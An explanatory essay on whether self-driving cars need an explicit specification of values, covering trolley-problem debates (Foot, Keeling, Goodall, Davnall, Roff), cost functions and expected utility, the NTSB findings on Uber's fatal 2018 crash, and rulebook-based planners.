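# Must Self-Driving Cars Be Given an Answer to What Is Valuable?

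## What a self-driving car has to be told about values

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Such cars already carry passengers through city streets with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, operates in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem for intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) describes passengers riding behind an empty driver's seat in Beijing's Yizhuang district. In Dubai, Uber customers have been able to ride in fully driverless cars from the Chinese company Baidu since August 2026, as Leggett reported in *Uber launches Baidu’s fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai* (2026). For more than a decade, philosophers and engineers have argued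 over whether the designers of such cars need a view about what is valuable and, if so, how detailed it must be. Writing down such a view is called value specification. It means stating what a machine should protect or pursue, and how much each thing counts, in a form that guides the machine's choices.

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The space between the cyclist's elbow and the side of the lorry is 1.8 metres wider than the car. The car could pass with 1.5 metres to spare on the cyclist's side and 30 centimetres on the lorry's, or with 90 centimetres on each. Leaving the cyclist 1.5 metres is safer for him if he wobbles, but more dangerous for the car's passenger if the lorry drifts. The car could also brake and wait, which would spare both of them the tight pass but would delay the passenger and could lead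 the driver behind to run into the car.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, argues in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) that crossing the centre line to give a cyclist more room is an ethical decision, because any activity that moves risk from one person to another involves ethics. His point covers much of ordinary driving. Here, an everyday driving choice means a routine decision about speed, distance or position that shifts small risks between road users.

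In heavy oncoming traffic, the car should probably wait behind the cyclist. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a simulation of nearly this scene. A driving program without ethical constraints tried to overtake as soon as it had steered clear of the cyclist's path, and closed to an uncomfortably small gap, while the constrained version stayed behind for the whole run. But only one of the experts whose views appear in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) said outright that the car should follow the cyclist. Another thought that hanging back with the opposite lane empty would seem "stupid" to human drivers, and a third expected the person in the car to take control and pass the cyclist to get to work on time. When there is some oncoming traffic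 but not much, someone has to decide how many minutes saved for the passenger justify a small chance of hitting the cyclist.

### Theories of value and theories of right action

A theory of value says which outcomes are good or bad, and how good or bad they are. A theory of right action says which acts are required, permitted or forbidden, whether or not outcomes alone decide this. The two are different, though easy to confuse. Even if deaths are the only bad outcome, it does not follow that the right act is the one that results in the fewest deaths.

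People can agree about what is valuable and still disagree about what a self-driving car may do, as a case from the philosopher Geoff Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019) shows. A motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, he will slide into the pedestrians and they will die. If it accelerates into him, he will die, but the collision will deflect the skid and the pedestrians will be unharmed. Suppose two engineers agree that every death is equally bad, and therefore that one death is a better outcome than several. One concludes that the car must accelerate. The other replies that accelerating would be killing a man, while braking would only be failing to save people from a danger the car did not create, so the car may brake. They disagree about what an agent may do to bring about the better outcome,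 and more data on survival rates would not settle that. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, because a requirement to kill the motorcyclist would demand too much.

Three families of moral theory recur in the literature on cars.

Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best results. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures results by total well-being and counts everyone's equally. A consequentialist therefore needs a theory of value first, and then needs only the facts and a calculation to find the right act.

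Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. It typically produces constraints, which are rules that forbid an act regardless of its benefits. An example would be a rule against deliberately driving into a bystander.

Contractualism bases morality on what people could justify to one another. In the version that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon made prominent, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Only individuals' objections to their own burdens count, so many small gains do not automatically outweigh one person's serious complaint.

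These differences also arise outside emergencies. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, discusses a patent in which an automated car travels in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimise total danger, the automated car would edge away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because a crash with the small car would do less harm overall. A consequentialist who cares only about total harm has no reason to object. But Goodall points out that over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. A contractualist could object that the drivers of small cars never agreed to this. Whether that objection succeeds depends on how large the shift in risk is and on what those drivers get in return, since they too benefit from motorways with fewer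 crashes.

### Turning values into a score

Software cannot act on an instruction like "be considerate to cyclists". It needs something it can compute, usually a cost function, which is a formula that scores possible paths. The planner, the part of the software that picks a path, can then choose the one with the lowest score. A reward function is the same kind of score with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Engineers use it to train a system by trial and error, so that the system learns to choose actions that scored well during training.

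Another patent, awarded to Google, gives a worked example, which Goodall reproduces. The car is stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and it could move into the left lane to see better. Each possible bad outcome gets a magnitude, which the software multiplies by the outcome's probability.

| Possible result of moving left | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
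| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses its present camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

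If the car has no turn planned, the last row drops out and the penalties add up to 8, which the software compares with the value of seeing the light. With a turn planned, they add up to 58, nearly all of it for the turn. Unlike the magnitudes, the probabilities are matters of fact, at least in principle, and engineers can improve the estimates with better sensors and more crash data. The magnitudes in this table make hitting one pedestrian exactly as bad as spoiling 2,000 right turns. Goodall says that the numbers are only examples and may not resemble anything in use, but any table of this kind will imply some such exchange rate. Patrick Lin (2016) argues in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* that science and engineering cannot discover these weights, and that people have to stipulate them.

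Which rows to include is also a choice. A formula that scored only the dangers to the car itself could make it drive safely for its passengers but carelessly toward everyone else. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot, and defines ethical driving as driving that considers the costs and benefits for all road users.

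Expected utility is the general form of the same calculation. "Utility" here means the value of an outcome, on whatever theory of value the designer has adopted. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(*a*) = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *a* is an act, such as overtaking now. Each *p* is the probability of a possible situation (the cyclist rides straight or wobbles), and the matching *u* is the value of the outcome if the car does *a* in that situation. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

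Lin describes a car carrying one passenger along a cliff road when a school bus comes round the bend, partly in the car's lane, with 28 children and a driver aboard. The car can brake and still hit the bus, or drive off the cliff. Suppose each of the 30 people has a one-in-three chance of dying in the collision. Braking then leads to ten expected deaths, while driving off the cliff leads to one certain death. If each death counts as −1, braking scores −10 and driving off the cliff scores −1. Braking scores better only if each person's chance of dying in the collision is below one in 30. Lin uses the case to show what follows from a simple principle that considers only the number of lives, not to recommend a policy.

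A designer can use the formula without siding with the consequentialists. Keeling notes that the description of an outcome can include how it came about, so a designer could give a lower value to an outcome in which the car kills a pedestrian than to one in which it allows a pedestrian to die. But large enough benefits will outweigh any finite penalty for killing, so a designer who believes in strict constraints, which no benefit can outweigh, has to rule out the forbidden acts before applying the formula.

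### The trolley driver and the tunnel

Much of the argument about self-driving cars uses a thought experiment from 1967, in which the English philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram. He can stay on his track and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think he may steer. Philosophers compare this with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think the surgeon must not do so. The numbers are the same in both cases, so these judgments seem to depend on something besides the number of deaths.

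Foot's explanation, as Keeling reports it, distinguishes negative duties, which forbid harming people, from positive duties, which require helping them. The tram driver will kill somebody whatever he does, and the duty not to kill five is stronger than the duty not to kill one. The surgeon must either kill one person or fail to aid five, and Foot thought killing the one was worse.

Later versions often replace the driver with a bystander at a switch. Goodall uses this version and puts the car's software in the bystander's place. The change matters on Foot's account, because a driver who holds his course kills five people, while a bystander who leaves the switch alone lets five people die. A program that is already steering a moving car looks much more like the driver, though it is closer to the bystander in the case of the skidding motorcyclist, where the danger comes from outside the car.

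Trolley cases became prominent in the debate about self-driving cars around 2014. Goodall answered the charge that they were too far-fetched to matter in a chapter published that year. Lin published an article titled "The Robot Car of Tomorrow May Just Be Programmed to Hit You", and Robohub followed it up that July with a *Reader poll* (2014) on how a car should behave in an unavoidable crash.

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, described the tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a narrow tunnel. A child runs out, trips and lies in the entrance. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you. The driver in Philippa Foot's tram problem was in no danger, but here the person in the car may die. Millar thought the case had no obviously correct answer,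 and he was at least as interested in who should give one. He compared the choice to an end-of-life decision in a hospital, which doctors leave to the patient.

The conflict between passenger and pedestrian then became the standard example. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016) reported that people in online studies approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger for the greater good, but would rather ride in cars that protected the passenger at all costs. The Moral Machine, an online survey, later put similar choices to the public.

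In this literature, a trolley case is an imagined choice between two acts with known outcomes, each of which harms someone. The example of the cyclist and the lorry has almost none of these features, since the car has many possible paths, none of them has a certain outcome, and most likely nobody gets hurt. Goodall suspects that journalists favour trolley cases because they are familiar and stark, and he worries that critics can dismiss the whole subject by attacking the example. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the 2016 studies, answers in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* that the trolley problem is an abstraction for trade-offs in general, including where a car sits in its lane and how aggressively it overtakes. The formula for expected utility helps to show what each side gets right. A trolley case is useless for estimating the probabilities (the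 *p*'s), because it stipulates them, but on Keeling's account it can test the utilities (the *u*'s) by showing whether something other than the amount of harm ought to affect how a designer values an outcome.

The underlying question is which values a self-driving car's decision-making should reflect, which Keeling calls the moral design problem. He thinks it arises whether the hard choices come in rare crashes or in ordinary traffic. He also thinks an answer could be an account of what makes the car's actions right or wrong, which engineers would consult while designing the software, rather than a set of instructions for the car to run through in an emergency. For the car behind the cyclist, such an account might determine whether a passenger's lost minute may count at all against the cyclist's risk of injury, and the engineers would then find a planner that drives accordingly.

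## Whether driving leaves a question of value open

The argument that driving leaves a question of value open has four steps. It is a response to an objection an engineer might raise, that philosophers invented the moral design problem. On this view, a good driver obeys the law, leaves enough room and brakes in time, and a program that does the same leaves no further question to settle.

1. A self-driving car has to select among actions that carry different risks for different people.
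2. Whatever it selects will favour some of those people's interests over others'.
3. The car's design largely determines what it selects.
4. So the design contains an answer, good or bad, to the question of whose interests matter and how much.

The first step is hard to deny once waiting counts as an action, as it does for the car behind the cyclist.

The second step is too strong, because it holds only where interests conflict, though they often do in traffic. If a branch lies across an empty road, stopping is better for everyone, so a car that stops favours nobody. Choosing at random would not avoid the problem, because a coin toss would give a passenger's lost minute the same weight as a cyclist's safety.

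As for the third, weather and other drivers also affect what happens, but the designers decide how the car responds to them.

### What the argument establishes

The "answer" in the last step could mean three things. It could mean that the car needs a complete moral theory that ranks every possible outcome and settles every hard case. It could mean that the designers must settle some priorities for driving, such as how much delay to accept for how much safety. Or it could mean only that the car's behaviour will show priorities, whether or not anyone chose them.

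It follows that the car's behaviour will show priorities. Suppose a car regularly overtakes a cyclist when this saves its passenger one minute and adds one in ten million to the cyclist's chance of dying, and nothing else is at stake. It drives as though a cyclist's life were worth at most ten million minutes of passengers' time, or about 19 years. If the same car waits when the added chance is one in a million, it drives as though a cyclist's life were worth at least a million minutes. An observer could work out both limits without seeing the code.

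However, a car's behaviour does not reveal a theory of what is valuable. A car that overtook on Monday and waited on Tuesday in identical conditions would not trade off time against safety in a consistent way. Even if a car always gave cyclists a wide berth, its designers might have made it do so because they thought cyclists had a right not to be endangered, or because their employer feared lawsuits.

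The argument needs another premise to show that designers *must* settle priorities, because all four steps could be true and a company could still sell the car without examining the matter. The "must" is moral, and it depends on the premise that people who can foresee and change how their product will spread risk among strangers ought to decide this deliberately. That premise seems hard to reject here. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) takes up a point from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids that courts are lenient towards a driver's snap judgement because the driver had no time to think. Designers do have time, and their decisions apply to every car built to their design. They might still meet the obligation by adopting priorities set by law or a public body.

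It does not follow that a self-driving car needs a complete moral theory, since no car needs a view about promises or punishment. Even within driving, a rule can guide choice without ranking every outcome. One such rule is "never pass within 1.5 metres of a cyclist or within a metre of an oncoming vehicle, and if no path satisfies both, wait". In the example of the cyclist and the lorry, the car had only 1.8 metres to divide between the two gaps, so under this rule it waits. The rule does not require a judgement about whether one passenger's broken arm is worse than two cyclists' bruises. Maximising expected utility, by contrast, requires a number for every outcome that might occur.

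Driving rules sometimes conflict. If a child steps into the road while another car follows close behind, a rule about distance ahead and a rule about not endangering the driver behind may together forbid every available action. The designers then need to specify which rule gives way. Setting the minimum gap for passing a cyclist at 1.5 metres rather than 1.2 also trades the cyclist's safety against other people's time. These choices set priorities for driving, but they are far from a complete theory of value.

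Most of the published objections target trolley cases. Only some of them also count against the need to settle priorities.

### Whether a car ever has to choose whom to hit

In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) reports complaints from people in the car and technology industries that trolley-like crashes are very unlikely and that talk of them stifles innovation. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a more careful version of the complaint, based on speed and control. A car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the crash. If it cannot, the stakes will probably be uneven, because the pedestrian may die while a passenger whose car hits a wall at that speed will survive. A car going fast enough to kill its passenger may have too little control to choose anything.

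Keeling mentions the usual counterexample. A self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus swerves into its lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge.

Simple mechanics partly supports Himmelreich's point, which looks stronger for city streets than for fast roads. A car at 30 kilometres an hour that brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, stops in a little over four metres. A collision is unavoidable only if somebody appears within about half a second's travel of the car, which is too little time for it to move far sideways. At 100 kilometres an hour the same braking takes about 48 metres, a distance the car would otherwise cover in 1.7 seconds. In that time a sideways acceleration a quarter as strong as the braking would shift the car about three metres, close to the width of a lane, though it would still have to straighten out.

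Recent simulations fit the low-speed half of this claim. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested driving models by inserting obstacles into their path. The researchers called a collision unavoidable if steady braking of up to 8 metres per second squared could not prevent it. Such collisions occurred only when the obstacle was half a second away, and made up 22% of those samples in one dataset and 28% in another. In *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024), which generated junction scenes meant to be dangerous, 141 of 3,730 simulated runs contained unavoidable collisions. Neither figure is a rate for real roads, because the researchers created the dangers. An unavoidable crash also doesn't necessarily give the car a choice of victim. The *ReactBench-AD* test considered only braking and the inserted object, so it doesn't show whether the car had such a choice.

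Crash records do not settle the matter either. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) sorted 322 collision reports from California into 24 types of situation. Rear-end crashes were the most frequent, and crashes at intersections were notably severe. But the types describe only how the vehicles were moving before the crash, so we cannot tell from them whether the car could have hit somebody else instead. The detailed analysis also covers only crashes with conventional vehicles, so it leaves out the cyclists and pedestrians who are central to the philosophers' examples.

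Crash rates at least set an upper limit on how often trolley cases occur, since every true trolley case ends in a crash. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) puts the average human driver at three crashes per million miles. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate of 12 trillion miles driven worldwide each year, and notes that one trolley case per 12 billion miles would still mean about 1,000 a year. At the human crash rate, one crash in 36,000 would then be a trolley case. But the rate of one per 12 billion miles is an assumption made for illustration, and the other figures are compatible with ten cases a year or ten thousand.

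Keeling's main reply does not depend on the number. He grants, for the sake of argument, that cars will never meet a trolley case, and points out that the objection then needs a further premise: a kind of case matters to the design of cars only if cars will actually meet it. He thinks this premise is false, and compares trolley cases with the ideal gas law in physics:

*PV* = *nRT*

Here *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *R* a constant and *T* the absolute temperature. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but physicists can still use the law to understand a good deal about real gases, because it shows how a few properties depend on one another. Trolley cases are supposed to do the same for morality. They vary one factor, such as whether the car kills someone or lets someone die,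 and hold everything else fixed. This is meant to show whether that factor affects what the car may do. If it does, there is some reason to expect it to matter in more complicated cases too.

Physicists can measure a real gas to find out how far the law is off and at what pressures it breaks down, but nobody has a comparable instrument for moral judgements, and this weakens the comparison. Keeling calls it a "not unreasonable" hope that verdicts about ideal cases carry over to real ones, and asks critics for a reason to think the relation is radically different on the road. Critics can fairly answer that the hope still needs support. They can also maintain that the rarity of such cases is a good reason not to build special crash programs. Keeling agrees, partly because a car would not know everyone's chances of survival.

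### Simply braking

Davnall thinks that even a car in an emergency has no dilemma. She considers a well-maintained car that will hit something whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking. Neither obstacle is a vehicle on the road. She thinks the car should brake in a straight line. Tyres have limited grip, so grip used for turning can't be used for braking, and a sharp swerve may make the car lose control. In a crowded place, an uncontrolled car is much more dangerous than a controlled stop. To justify swerving, the car would need detailed information about what it was about to hit, which its sensors are unlikely to supply. Davnall quotes a Google engineer, Andrew Chatham, who said in 2016 that the answer is almost always "slam on the brakes".

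This is persuasive as a default for emergencies, but it has a drawback. Davnall discusses a case of Lin's in which a car can swerve left and kill an eight-year-old girl, swerve right and kill an 80-year-old woman, or go straight on and kill both. Under her policy, the car would brake and go straight on. She can reply that no real car could predict with certainty that both would die, whereas braking reliably reduces the force of the impact. But that reply depends on assuming that the car should take the least risky course overall and that the people directly ahead have no special claim to be spared. Designers who adopted her policy would still be making these assumptions about what matters, even though they are reasonable ones.

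Davnall limits the argument to emergencies involving a single vehicle. On a busy road, a hard stop shifts some of the danger to the driver behind. The policy also applies only once a collision is imminent. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that self-driving cars also distribute risk in regular traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that a heuristic such as "hitting the brakes" does not remove the ethical questions this raises. Making an emergency stop for everyone at the kerb would make a car useless as transport and endanger the drivers behind it, so its designers have to decide how early and how hard it should brake when a pedestrian near a crossing might step out.

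### Avoiding harm as the only goal

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and his coauthors, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that the dilemmas are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. In a 2019 version that Keeling quotes, they wrote that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, and that improvements in self-driving cars are "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas".

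Keeling accepts that trolley cases will not help anyone build a car that is better at avoiding harm, but he says that is not what they are for. They can test whether harm is the only thing that matters. If it were, Foot's surgeon would have to kill the patient, and the car would have to accelerate into the skidding motorcyclist. Keeling rejects both conclusions, so on his view the amount of harm cannot be all that matters. It also seems to matter whether the car does the harm or merely allows it.

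De Freitas and his colleagues have a reply, because "avoid harm" is ambiguous. It can mean that a car should avoid causing harm, in which case the car may brake and leave the motorcyclist alone. But then they have accepted the distinction between doing and allowing that Keeling wanted to establish. If they mean that the car should minimise harm from any source, they have to accept that it must kill the motorcyclist. Some consequentialists would readily accept that, so Keeling's case shows what the harm-only view commits its holders to but does not refute it. Keeling may also be attacking a stronger claim than his opponents made, since a "main safety goal" need not be the only thing that matters morally.

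On either reading, the goal leaves open whose harm designers should reduce when more room for the cyclist means less room between the passenger and the lorry. If avoiding harm were the car's only goal, it would also be a reason never to drive. De Freitas himself does not seem to think that ordinary driving is free of such questions. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021), in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, describe driving behaviour as an ethically relevant part of these vehicles. They propose testing for the common sense that people presume in human drivers, and suggest that people probably should not presume it in automated vehicles.

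### Risk and certainty

In 2016 Nyholm and Smids argued that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes like those in a trolley case. Someone programming a car has only probabilities, and often does not know how bad a collision would be.

Nyholm and Smids added that trolley cases leave out responsibility. Nyholm says that students often ask whether they would go to prison for pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, and that their teachers tell them to set the question aside. Nobody can set responsibility aside after a real crash. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016. Tesla denied responsibility when a driver using its Autopilot system died later that year. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018, the company offered her family a financial settlement.

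Keeling concedes that trolley cases cannot supply the whole answer, because they omit responsibility and any special duty a manufacturer may have to its passengers. But he argues that they are still relevant, because if killing people is morally different from letting them die, that difference is no less relevant when other facts also matter morally. This may be too quick, since one fact can change the importance of another. Nyholm cites the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, who both think that a person whose recklessness created a danger may have to bear more of the risk. If the motorcyclist had been racing, the reasons against driving into him might well be weaker, but we cannot learn how much weaker from a case in which everyone is equally innocent.

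On risk, Keeling's answer uses the formula for expected utility. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb may step out, and a designer gives −1,000 to hitting her and −5 to the jolt of hard braking, which would certainly prevent the collision. If *p* is the probability that she steps out, then

EU(carry on) = −1,000*p*

EU(brake) = −5

Braking scores better whenever *p* is above 0.5%. A trolley case corresponds to *p* = 1, where she is certain to step out. Going from certainty to risk changes *p* but not the values −1,000 and −5, which trolley cases are meant to test. Someone has to define utility before expected utility can be calculated.

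Davnall's argument can be used to reply. She denies that anyone can settle which outcomes are good before considering risk, and borrows an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. A city is deciding whether to build a sports stadium, and any large building project carries a small risk that workers will die. The planners are likely to argue about how much to spend on safety equipment, and they cannot state that question without talking about risk. If the decision is described only by its outcomes, it looks like an exchange of a few lives for a lot of entertainment.

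This is a bigger problem for trolley cases than for expected utility. A pedestrian might get home unhurt after a car passes her at walking pace, or after a car misses her by ten centimetres at 50 kilometres an hour. Perhaps the second outcome is worse because the car put her life at risk. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough for a designer to include this risk in the utilities. But a trolley case could not have revealed it, because its outcomes are certain and nobody in it runs a risk that fails to materialise. Critics can therefore argue that trolley cases miss at least one thing that a car's utilities may need to reflect, and can also question whether small risks to many people should simply be added up, as the formula requires.

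None of this removes the need for a prior account of value. A designer who distrusts trolley cases still needs the −1,000 and the −5, or a rule that serves the same purpose. Nyholm's more recent view is milder than the 2016 article might suggest. He now holds that the comparison with trolley cases is useful even where they differ from real crashes, because working out the differences helps clarify what matters about the real ones.

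### Trolley cases as a distraction

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, calls the trolley problem a red herring in thinking about self-driving cars. She expects such a car to plan with a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for acting step by step when sensors give incomplete information. The car keeps revising its estimate of the situation and picks actions for their likely long-run reward, so there is no single moment of choice like the one in the trolley problem. Teaching it to handle trolley cases would take hundreds or thousands of practice runs, and somebody would have to specify the right answer in advance. Meanwhile, she says, people neglect other effects of the technology. Shops might use self-driving cars to serve affluent customers better while poor districts without a supermarket gain nothing, and cities might fence pedestrians off from the road.

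Roff objects to how much attention trolley cases get, and she could be right even if everything Keeling says about them is true. The cases can be relevant, as he shows, without deserving so many articles. But her argument supports the claim that designers must settle priorities. She insists that people have to make a car's tasks and rewards explicit, and that engineers must decide how to trade one objective against another, such as saving energy against comfort. She writes, "Unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help", which is close to Keeling's point about expected utility.

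Other critics of the trolley problem also replace it with questions about value. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars, researchers discuss key ethical questions self-driving cars present*, Stephen Zoepf, who ran Stanford's centre for automotive research, calls the debate unproductive and says he would rather ask how much risk society will accept and how fast automated cars should be allowed to travel. Beard notes in *The problem with the trolley problem* that the trolley's brakes have already failed when the story begins, whereas a self-driving car has to monitor itself and pull over when the risk of failure becomes too high. Someone has to decide the level of risk at which the car should pull over.

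Nyholm recounts how the novelist Dorothy Allison responded to a similar puzzle about whether to send the only lifeboat to one person or to five. She refused to choose, and said the proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The equivalent question about the bus on the bridge is how fast the car was going and how much room it had left itself. Everyday driving choices like these affect how often emergencies arise and how bad they are. The engineering paper *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* similarly calls for cars that do more than react ethically in rare, high-risk situations.

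Himmelreich thinks that the hard questions lie in these mundane situations and that a city or a society has to agree on the answers. One of his examples is a crossing that the car cannot see clearly. A human driver told to slow down knows roughly what to do, but software needs a more exact instruction, and the right speed depends on how closely another car is following and how likely pedestrians are in that neighbourhood at that hour. The same software also drives a whole fleet, so a small adjustment to it becomes a policy for every car.

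Suppose a million cars each pass ten such crossings a day, and a slower approach reduces the chance of killing someone by one in a billion each time. Over a year, that would save between three and four lives. If slowing down adds two seconds per crossing, it would also add about 230 years to the total travel time of the people in the cars.

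## Where value judgements enter the driving software

An engineer who wants a car to approach blind crossings more slowly can change any of several parts of its software. In a modular design, the software detects and classifies objects around the car, predicts how they will move, scores possible paths and follows the best one. If this process breaks down, the car needs a fallback, such as a human driver or a safe place to stop. The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg shows how designers' priorities can enter at each stage. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash.

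### From sensing to steering

Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road, and the car's sensors detected her nearly six seconds before impact. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB findings quoted in Streetsblog's *Uber's software flaws led to fatal crash* (2019). Whatever the reason for the omission, it gave people who crossed outside a crosswalk less protection.

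The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, so it could not predict her path correctly. Prediction involves value judgements as well as facts, because designers have to decide which unlikely movements the car should prepare for. A planner that considers only a pedestrian's most probable path ignores a 10% chance that she will step into the road.

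With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, as WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports. Braking could still have softened the impact, but a feature called "action suppression" held back any planned braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added it to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers almost 17 metres in one second. The delay implied that avoiding needless hard stops was worth responding late to some real emergencies.

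The fallback was a human operator, who began braking only after the car had hit Herzberg. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", as Fortune (2018) reported.

A driverless taxi needs a different fallback. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated the junctions as four-way stops but sometimes asked for a "confirmation check" before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the requests created a backlog, and some stopped cars blocked other Waymo cars, as a commentary from Stanford CIS noted. Waiting for confirmation may be cautious for one car but a bad policy for a fleet that can clog a city. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park,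 then announced a software update to let them cross such junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

### A planner that minimises weighted costs

A weighted cost function scores each possible path on features such as clearance, delay and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). It multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results. The planner repeats the scoring several times a second as the scene changes.

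Suppose that a car behind a cyclist uses this formula:

cost = 100 × (metres by which the gap falls short of 1.5) + 1 × (seconds of delay)

Passing with a gap of one metre carries a penalty of 50, and waiting carries a penalty of 1 per second. The car therefore waits if the delay would be 20 seconds, but passes if it would be more than 50. Doubling the weight that produces the passing penalty would make the car wait for up to 100 seconds.

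Engineers set these weights, and anyone with access to the code can read and edit them, but the meaning of a particular weight is harder to determine. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that the effect of a hand-set collision penalty depends heavily on the size of the other rewards and penalties. They say the same limitations extend to the formulas in modular planners. If an engineer adds a penalty for hard braking to make the ride smoother, the car may become less likely to brake for a cyclist, even though the weight on the cyclist's safety hasn't changed.

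### Ordered rules

Designers can instead rank the car's rules, so that obeying a lower rule never makes up for breaking a higher one. If clearance ranks above delay, the car behind the cyclist waits until it can pass with enough room, however long that takes.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for comparing a car's possible paths, which the self-driving car company nuTonomy used. Each rule measures how badly a path violates some requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority, though some rules may not be ranked against each other. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y*, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less.

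One of their examples has a car approaching an obstacle in its lane, with four paths available:

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stay behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| *b*: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| *c*: go round it | No | Yes | No |
| *d*: go round it by a longer route | No | Yes | No |

Not being blocked ranks highest and a short route ranks lowest. The car takes *b* if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and *c* if the order is reversed. If the designers do not care which of those two rules ranks higher, they can leave them unranked, and the rulebook then excludes *a* and *d* but allows either *b* or *c*.

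An experiment with a real planner shows that the order of the rules can change which collision a car ends up in. Censi and colleagues had the planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. They limited the car's braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because that path gave the car more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, which was a harder crash but not the car's fault.

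Censi and colleagues say that this example captures responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules from Mobileye, then owned by Intel. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents it as an interpretable mathematical model of the minimum requirements for safety. The model can work as a layer on top of any planner. If every car followed the rules, there would supposedly be no accidents. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) reads the rules as forbidding aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving, and argues that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts.

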